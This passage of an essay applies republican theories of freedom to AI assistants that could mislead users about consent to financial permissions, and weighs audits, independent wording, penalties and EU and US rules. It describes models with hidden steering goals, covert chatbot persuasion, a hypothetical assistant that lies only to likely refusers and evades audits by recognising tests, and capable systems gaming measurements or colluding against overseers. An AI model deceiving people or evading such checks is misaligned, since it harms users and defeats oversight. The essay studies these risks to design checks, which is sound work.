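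Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one. The model had a hidden goal of steering them towards one of the funds, while a control group read cards slanted towards the same fund.

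People who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to favouring the other fund, and more likely to stake a bonus on their final strategy. On both measures, the researchers found no significant difference between a model told to use manipulative tactics and one told not to deceive. The model was less effective in experiments about health supplements, so testing an assistant's influence over which sleep supplements people take may be a poor way to predict its influence over their savings.

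### From an average to Ana

An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that 12 people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved. Someone who goes from 20 to 32 still opposes the policy, and would presumably still refuse to sign anything supporting it. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, fewer than half of the people who initially opposed a position (48 percent) supported it after talking to the AI, and some of them might have changed their minds without it.

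We can learn more from yes-or-no choices. If each person has a fixed response to each chatbot, the book experiment implies that between 34 and 61 people in a hundred would choose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot but not with the neutral one. But the experiment can't identify those people, and it doesn't show that a chatbot could get a particular reader to choose a particular book. A master's power over a slave is much more reliable than the power shown here.

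Republicans don't need the assistant's influence to be so reliable, however. On Pettit's account, a lie interferes with someone even if it fails to change their answer, so the assistant's power to *interfere* with Ana depends mainly on whether it could deceive her at little risk. There is stronger evidence that it could. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People in these conversations usually couldn't check what they heard, and Ana is in the same position if nobody else is checking the assistant.

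### Having the power and using it

The models in these experiments were persuasive because researchers told them to be. This is a sensible way to measure a power, since it shows what a system can do when someone wants it done. Records of ordinary conversations measure how often anyone uses that power, and a system can have it even if no one does. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved people's political views when instructed to argue for a side, but the same models had no detectable effect when they answered naturally. A defender of negative liberty would find the lack of effect in natural answers reassuring, but a republican would still worry that the models can change people's views when instructed to.

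Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in conversations about public policy. These tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of its responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Neither figure estimates *q*, the probability that an ordinary assistant lies to Ana, because an ordinary assistant may have no hidden goal. The frequency of manipulation was also a poor guide to its success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* change in people's beliefs, so an auditor who only counted manipulative sentences could rate a clumsy system as more powerful than a skilful one.

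A field experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that persuasive AI has much power outside the laboratory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the single open conversation moved them by 21.

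Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks getting people's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world as it does in studies.

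The stealthy chatbot in the field experiment tried to change people's minds without holding back and mostly failed, which is evidence that its power was small in that setting. Republican theorists of freedom therefore can't dismiss the experiment as measuring only the use of a power. A chatbot that rarely gets an opportunity to mislead people about a subject has little power over what they think about it.

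But this is less reassuring for Ana than for voters. The stealthy chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, whereas an assistant that asks for permission to manage her savings raises the subject itself, and she has to rely on its description to answer. That makes her more like the people who had the single persuasive conversation. But their chatbot argued openly, while a lying assistant would have to hide what it was doing. That might reduce its power, as it did in the book experiment, where the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent.

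### An experiment on real consent

Researchers could measure a range like Ana's by studying a real request for permission. A bank might ask customers whether a budgeting service may read their transactions for three months. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) offers a way to find decisions that people care about. Participants named a real decision of their own, and the researchers turned it into a statement to debate, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." But agreeing with a statement isn't consenting to anything, so participants in the new experiment would have to grant or refuse an actual permission.

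The researchers would assign customers at random to five groups.

| The AI's instructions | What the group's answers would measure |
|---|---|
| Read out the plain terms | How many people agree without steering |
| Get a yes, with lies allowed | The top of the full range |
| Get a no, with lies allowed | The bottom of the full range |
| Get a yes, using only accurate statements | The top of the range without lies |
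| Get a no, using only accurate statements | The bottom of the range without lies |

If the answers ran from 0.10 to 0.95 with lies allowed and from 0.45 to 0.75 without them, the ability to lie would widen the range from 0.30 to 0.85, an increase of 0.55. Accurate statements can also mislead, so the researchers should test whether each customer has understood the terms before recording an answer.

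Nobody could steer the same customer towards yes and then towards no as if the first conversation had never happened, so the experiment would give only upper and lower limits on the number of people the AI could redirect. With Ana's numbers, the AI could redirect at least 85 customers in a hundred, as before, and at most 90, because 10 say yes even when it pushes for a no.

To avoid harming anyone, the researchers would have to explain the deception and ask participants again before any permission took effect. The second answers would also show whether learning of the deception changes people's choices. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. But researchers can't ethically trick people into risking their life savings, so they would have to guess how well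 the results apply to the most serious decisions.

The measured range would also be a minimum, because different instructions or further training might widen it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model that moved opinions by about 6 points. They trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade best and used it to select the first model's replies. The effect rose to about 9 points, making the small model at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A bank that tested Ana's assistant in the spring could therefore underestimate what its developer could make it do by the summer.

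## Which institutional checks would remove the domination

Suppose the developer sincerely promises that its assistant will never mislead Ana. A republican will welcome the promise but won't think it frees her, because the developer can break it. To remove domination, a check has to take the matter out of the power holder's discretion. It must protect Ana even if the people who could mislead her start wanting to, whereas a promise only makes that less likely.

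One way to apply this standard is to imagine that the developer decides tomorrow to mislead her, and ask what would happen. The attempt fails if an outside inspector compares the assistant's description with the real accounts before the bank moves any money. But if the only obstacle is an ethics committee that the developer appointed, the developer can dissolve it first.

Facebook's Oversight Board can reverse the company's decisions about what users may post, but Aytac (2022) argues in *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy* that such bodies still depend on the goodwill of the companies' executives. Pettit wants people's access to such checks to be unconditional, so someone other than the power holder has to decide whether a check continues.

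A check can meet the standard without making it impossible to mislead Ana. Pettit also accepts checks that replace the option of interfering with one that carries a penalty. A shopkeeper isn't at the mercy of every passer-by with a brick, although any of them could break the window, because they would probably be punished severely.

### What a watchful person could detect

Philosophers have already argued about how to check a power to influence choices, in a debate about whether governments should nudge their citizens. A government might, for example, enrol all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Critics say that even a well-meaning government dominates people if it can steer them in this way. Schmidt sets out their argument roughly as follows:

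1. The power to nudge people is a power to influence their lives.
2. Such a power dominates people unless they control it, either directly or through others.
3. They can control it only if the power and its use are suitably transparent.
4. By their nature, nudges can't be suitably transparent.
5. So people don't control the power to nudge, and it dominates them.

Schmidt accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Some critics defend that step by claiming that nudges stop working once people know about them. In reply, Schmidt cites an experiment in which the default answer on a form about people's future medical care still worked after researchers told them about it. If openness does weaken some nudges, Schmidt thinks governments should accept the loss.

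This reply works for defaults because people can know about a default and still be happy to go along with it. A lie usually stops working when people know about it, and Schmidt doesn't defend nudges that involve lying. Full transparency would therefore take away most of the assistant's power, which is more than it takes from a government's power to nudge.

Critics also doubt that nudges can be transparent enough. Announcing the general technique isn't sufficient. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, reject subliminal advertising even by a government that announces it, because nobody could monitor it. But requiring everyone to notice every nudge would be too strict, since an absent-minded person can miss an obvious one. Schmidt adopts the philosopher Luc Bovens's standard that a watchful person must be able to detect each nudge with reasonable effort and understand its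 purpose. Many ordinary regulations meet this standard. For example, most drivers don't know how safety rules shaped their car, but they could find out.

By this standard, the notice warning Ana that the assistant *could* mislead her is inadequate, because it describes only the technique. Whether she could detect a lie depends on the lie. She could learn with one phone call that a rival account hasn't closed, but she might need an accountant to find a mistake in a thirty-year forecast.

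Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, want people to have the *opportunity* to be watchful about what matters to them, through some basic education and a public registry of the nudges their government uses. If a nudge were acceptable only when someone with no training would spot it, governments would lose many useful nudges. Training everybody to spot all of them would be exhausting and might not work, since one study found that the wording of a choice still influences careful thinkers. Expert whistleblowers would help, but everyone else would depend on them.

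They also cite evidence that people are more likely to notice an influence when it pushes against a strong and settled preference. People who could go either way are therefore the least protected, and they may also be the easiest to redirect. A registry works for a government that uses the same nudge on everyone, but an assistant can write a new description for each customer. To find out how it influenced Ana, a watchful person would need a record of her conversation.

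Schmidt acknowledges that transparency alone doesn't give citizens control. A prisoner who can watch the guards through a glass wall is still their prisoner. Schmidt therefore also requires citizens to have an equal share in directing the power, including after a policy has begun. They can exercise that share through elections, courts, regulators and groups that watch the government on their behalf.

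Schmidt then argues against the critics that public regulation can leave people *less* dominated, because private companies already nudge them, usually without transparency or democratic control. A government can replace a company's nudge, for example by requiring plain cigarette packets, or demand better defaults, such as stricter privacy settings. It can also counter it with a nudge of its own, such as traffic-light labels on food, and sometimes the threat of regulation is enough. Counter-nudging seems the weakest of these options for an AI system, because the warnings and labels did little in the book experiment.

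### Contestation

Pettit doesn't think elections give people enough control over a government, because a majority or a group of officials can ignore everyone else. He adds *contestation*, the ability to challenge a decision before a body that can overturn it. As Aytac explains, contestation restrains officials even when nobody uses it, because officials who expect to have to justify themselves learn which reasons other people will accept and stop making proposals they couldn't defend.

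Many complaint procedures fall short of this. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes the "yellow card" with which national parliaments can object that a proposed EU law would take over something better left to member states. If enough of them object, the European Commission must review its proposal, but it may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about strikes and other collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because member states' governments didn't support the proposal, not because it accepted the objection. The parliaments got a hearing and the result they wanted, but they couldn't have forced the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

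People also need to know what they are contesting. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as they were warned about its limitations. The developer of COMPAS kept its workings a trade secret, so a defendant could appeal the sentence but couldn't inspect how the score was calculated.

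Ana has a more basic problem, because if the assistant misleads her, she won't know she has anything to complain about. Somebody else, such as a consumer group with access to the records, has to be able to complain for her. The body that hears the complaint must also be able to cancel her permission and return her money. A complaints desk that can only ask the developer to reconsider would have the same limit as the yellow card.

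Aytac points out that private companies can also interfere with contestation. Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston organisation, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. A company that can decide who takes part in public debate has power over people as citizens as well as customers, which Aytac calls *quasi-public domination*. An AI developer could acquire a similar power if people began asking its assistant whether a complaint about the developer was worth making. The developer could then discourage the complaints that were supposed to keep it in check.

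### Leaving, or fighting back

Schmidt gives three reasons why Ana would still need these checks even if she could take her business elsewhere. A company that loses a customer doesn't learn which of its practices drove her away, and may respond with more aggressive marketing. Customers also can't respond to an influence they haven't noticed. The most important reason is that markets can reward successful manipulation. Suppose an honest assistant and a deceptive one each approach 1,000 people in Ana's position. The honest one wins about 600 customers and the deceptive one about 950, so competition favours the deceptive one unless people find out.

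Leaving may also become harder with time. Aytac thinks users' consent to a social network's terms means little when leaving would cut them off from the main place for public debate. Ana can easily leave her assistant on the first day, but after ten years it may hold all her records and make payments she no longer knows how to make herself. By then it may have improved her finances considerably, but that wouldn't free her either. Aytac compares users to debtors. A loan gives debtors more options, but it can also give the lender power over which ones they take.

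Instead of leaving, Ana could acquire some power of her own, such as an AI agent that can damage the developer's business whenever she likes. The developer would then have a reason to treat her well. But Schmidt argues in another paper, *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), that two equally powerful people can each dominate the other. His main example is widespread gun ownership, where two neighbours are at each other's mercy because each can shoot the other at will.

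Threats of retaliation add a penalty for interference, so they reduce domination somewhat on Pettit's 2024 formula. A power to block would be better than a power to retaliate. If Ana's agent can freeze a transfer but can't damage the developer, it protects her without letting her dominate the developer. The assistant would have to be unable to interfere with the agent, and Ana would need some control over the agent, or it would dominate her instead.

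### Five checks on the assistant

The table applies five checks to Ana's case. The second column gives the assistant's range, which is 0.85 without any check.

| Check | Range | What the assistant or developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body writes the terms, and Ana hears nothing else | 0 | Choose when to ask |
| An independent adviser corrects any lie, but only half of customers consult one | 0.425 on average | Mislead those who don't consult the adviser |
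| Auditors read one conversation in a hundred afterwards | 0.85 | Lie to a few people without discovery |
| Ana can withdraw her permission at any time, at no cost | 0.85 | Keep the permission until she discovers the lie |
| A regulator fines the developer for each lie it proves | 0.85 | Lie when discovery is unlikely |

**Independent wording** is the only one of the five checks that removes the whole range, and only if the assistant can't talk to Ana about the decision beforehand. Timing would still matter. If 66 people in a hundred agreed to the terms on a Friday evening and 54 on a Monday morning, an assistant that chose when to ask would have a range of 0.12 without saying anything false. The bank could easily prevent this by sending the terms at a time Ana had chosen in advance and giving her a week to answer.

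The body that writes the terms also gains a power, since two accurate descriptions can lead people to choose differently. It should publish its wording and let customers' groups challenge it. Customers could even choose the wording themselves. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, an argument for letting the people affected decide such things. If each of 101 customers has a 60 percent chance of recognising the better wording and judges independently, a majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But as Steingrüber and Baum note, voters' judgements are rarely independent. If all 101 relied on the assistant's summary of the two wordings, their vote might be no more reliable than one person's.

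**An independent adviser.** Suppose half of customers consult the adviser whatever the assistant tells them. The assistant's encouraging misdescription then produces a yes with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, and its discouraging one with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35. The range of 0.425 is an average over customers who see the adviser and are safe, and customers who don't and are as exposed as before. The assistant might also push the range back towards 0.85 by persuading people that advice would be a waste of money. To prevent this, the bank should refuse to act until the adviser has spoken to the customer.

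**Audits.** If an assistant lies to one in a hundred of its million customers, it tells about 10,000 lies, and auditors who read a random 1 percent of the conversations will come across about 100 of them. But if it lies only to Ana, they have a 99 percent chance of missing it. Random audits are therefore good at exposing a policy of lying but give a particular person little protection. They can also miss the watchful assistant, which lies only to people who are about to refuse. To catch it, auditors would have to test it on simulated customers who are inclined to refuse, without it recognising the test. The developer should also be unable to edit the records.

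**Withdrawal.** Customers may not notice a lie in time to withdraw, so suppose that a month after a customer agrees, the bank sends her the plain terms, and her permission lapses unless she confirms it. If customers answer these terms as they would have at the start, between 55 and 60 in 100 will still have given permission after an encouraging lie, close to the 60 who would have agreed without any lie. But after a discouraging lie, at most 10 in 100 will have given permission, because the bank doesn't write to people who refused. The lasting range is between 0.45 and 0.60, and nearly all of it is the assistant's power to make people refuse. The bank could remove that power too by writing to everyone, although the assistant could still do harm in the first month.

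**Penalties.** Suppose the developer earns £40 from each customer it misleads and expects regulators to prove one lie in a hundred. Lying loses money on average only if the fine is more than £4,000. A large enough fine reduces the developer's domination of Ana, because the developer can no longer mislead her at little risk. The fine affects the assistant only through the developer, which may respond by training the assistant to be more honest. That training makes a lie less likely but may leave the assistant just as able to tell one.

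These checks work better together. The bank could ask for Ana's permission itself, using independently written terms, and wait a day before acting. The assistant could still advise her, but inspectors could read its advice and reverse the result if it lied. These checks also have drawbacks. The bank can't adapt standard terms to Ana's particular questions, and some people will give up on a useful service if they have to wait for an adviser.

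### What current rules cover

Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning what the assistant could do to Ana. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first legal framework for AI. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

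The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A lie that cost Ana her savings would probably qualify, but one that led her to move them to a slightly worse account might not. The restrained assistant doesn't break the rule, since it deceives nobody. The ban might apply to the watchful assistant before it lies to anyone, because it also covers putting such a system on the market. But it mostly governs the use of the power, and limits the power itself only to the extent that fines make using it risky.

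EU lawmakers revised the AI Act in 2026. The changes make compliance easier for companies but keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents member states' governments, then approved the revision, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the research project ALFIE, explains that the revision delays some requirements and extends the restrictions on harmful uses to nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

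The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). One transparency rule requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This isn't enough for Ana by Bovens's standard, because knowing she is talking to a machine doesn't help her tell which of its statements are false.

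The Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on the same day, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Unlike the ban, this requirement concerns what a model can do, even if nobody has used it to manipulate people. But the code mainly addresses large-scale harm, and it lets developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Pettit would object that the power holder is helping to set the terms.

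American states have passed laws about reporting and audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

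An independent audit is formally an external check, but it would help Ana only if the auditors tested what the assistant could do to customers. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Reporting rules also apply after something has gone wrong, so they restrict how a power is used more than they restrict the power itself.

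Developers set their own policies on manipulation and can reverse them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution in which it tells its Claude models not to deceive or manipulate people.

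A law can make such a policy enforceable. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so customers still depend on its good will for what the rules contain.

### When the checkers can't follow

All of these checks require someone who can tell whether the assistant has misled a customer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that republican theory assumes people have this ability. To contest a decision, people have to understand it well enough to recognise that it is arbitrary, which requires abilities roughly comparable to those of whoever made it. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they might have a legal right to overrule it but not know when they should.

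The paper compares such a system with a central bank. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers with help from their own economists, and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a vastly more capable system, the checks would all fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the system is doing.

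Suppose three checks on the assistant each miss one lie in five. If they fail independently, a lie gets past all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If they all miss the same lies, because no human can recognise them, the probability is 20 percent, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't lower it.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a system. Its reasoning may be *opaque*, meaning that people lack the tools to see it, which better research could fix, or *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access. Only the second is a permanent obstacle. Neither matters much for the simplest lies, because an inspector can find out whether an account has closed without understanding how the assistant thinks. The objection is much stronger for selective truth. A very capable assistant might know that mentioning one true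 fact before another would change Ana's answer, and an auditor could read every word without seeing anything wrong.

One reply is to judge the system by its results. The bank could show standard terms to 1,000 randomly chosen customers and let the assistant describe the choice to another 1,000. If 60 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second agree, the gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, so the assistant probably changed some people's answers, even if nobody can say how. The bank would still have to work out whether the assistant had steered people or just explained the terms better. The paper adds that a far more capable system could anticipate such measurements and influence them. It might steer equal numbers of people in each direction, so that the total stayed at 60 percent.

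Several AI systems could also check one another. This would protect people from the failure of any single system, provided the systems didn't share the same faults or cooperate against their overseers. But people who couldn't judge the first system might be no better able to judge the ones that checked it. They would be safer but would still depend on systems they couldn't control.

The paper also suggests structural constraints that would hold however capable the system was, although it notes that nobody has shown how to build them for a superintelligence. For a narrow task like asking Ana's permission, the bank could let the assistant only choose between two approved texts, but this would still leave it some power. Suppose that out of 100 people, 55 would agree whichever text they saw, 5 would agree only to the first, and 5 only to the second. Each text would get 60 yeses if everyone saw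 it, but an assistant that could predict each person's reaction could get anywhere from 55 to 65 by choosing which text each person saw. With a single text, the assistant would not have this power, however well it understood Ana, as long as it had no other way to reach her and didn't choose when she read it.
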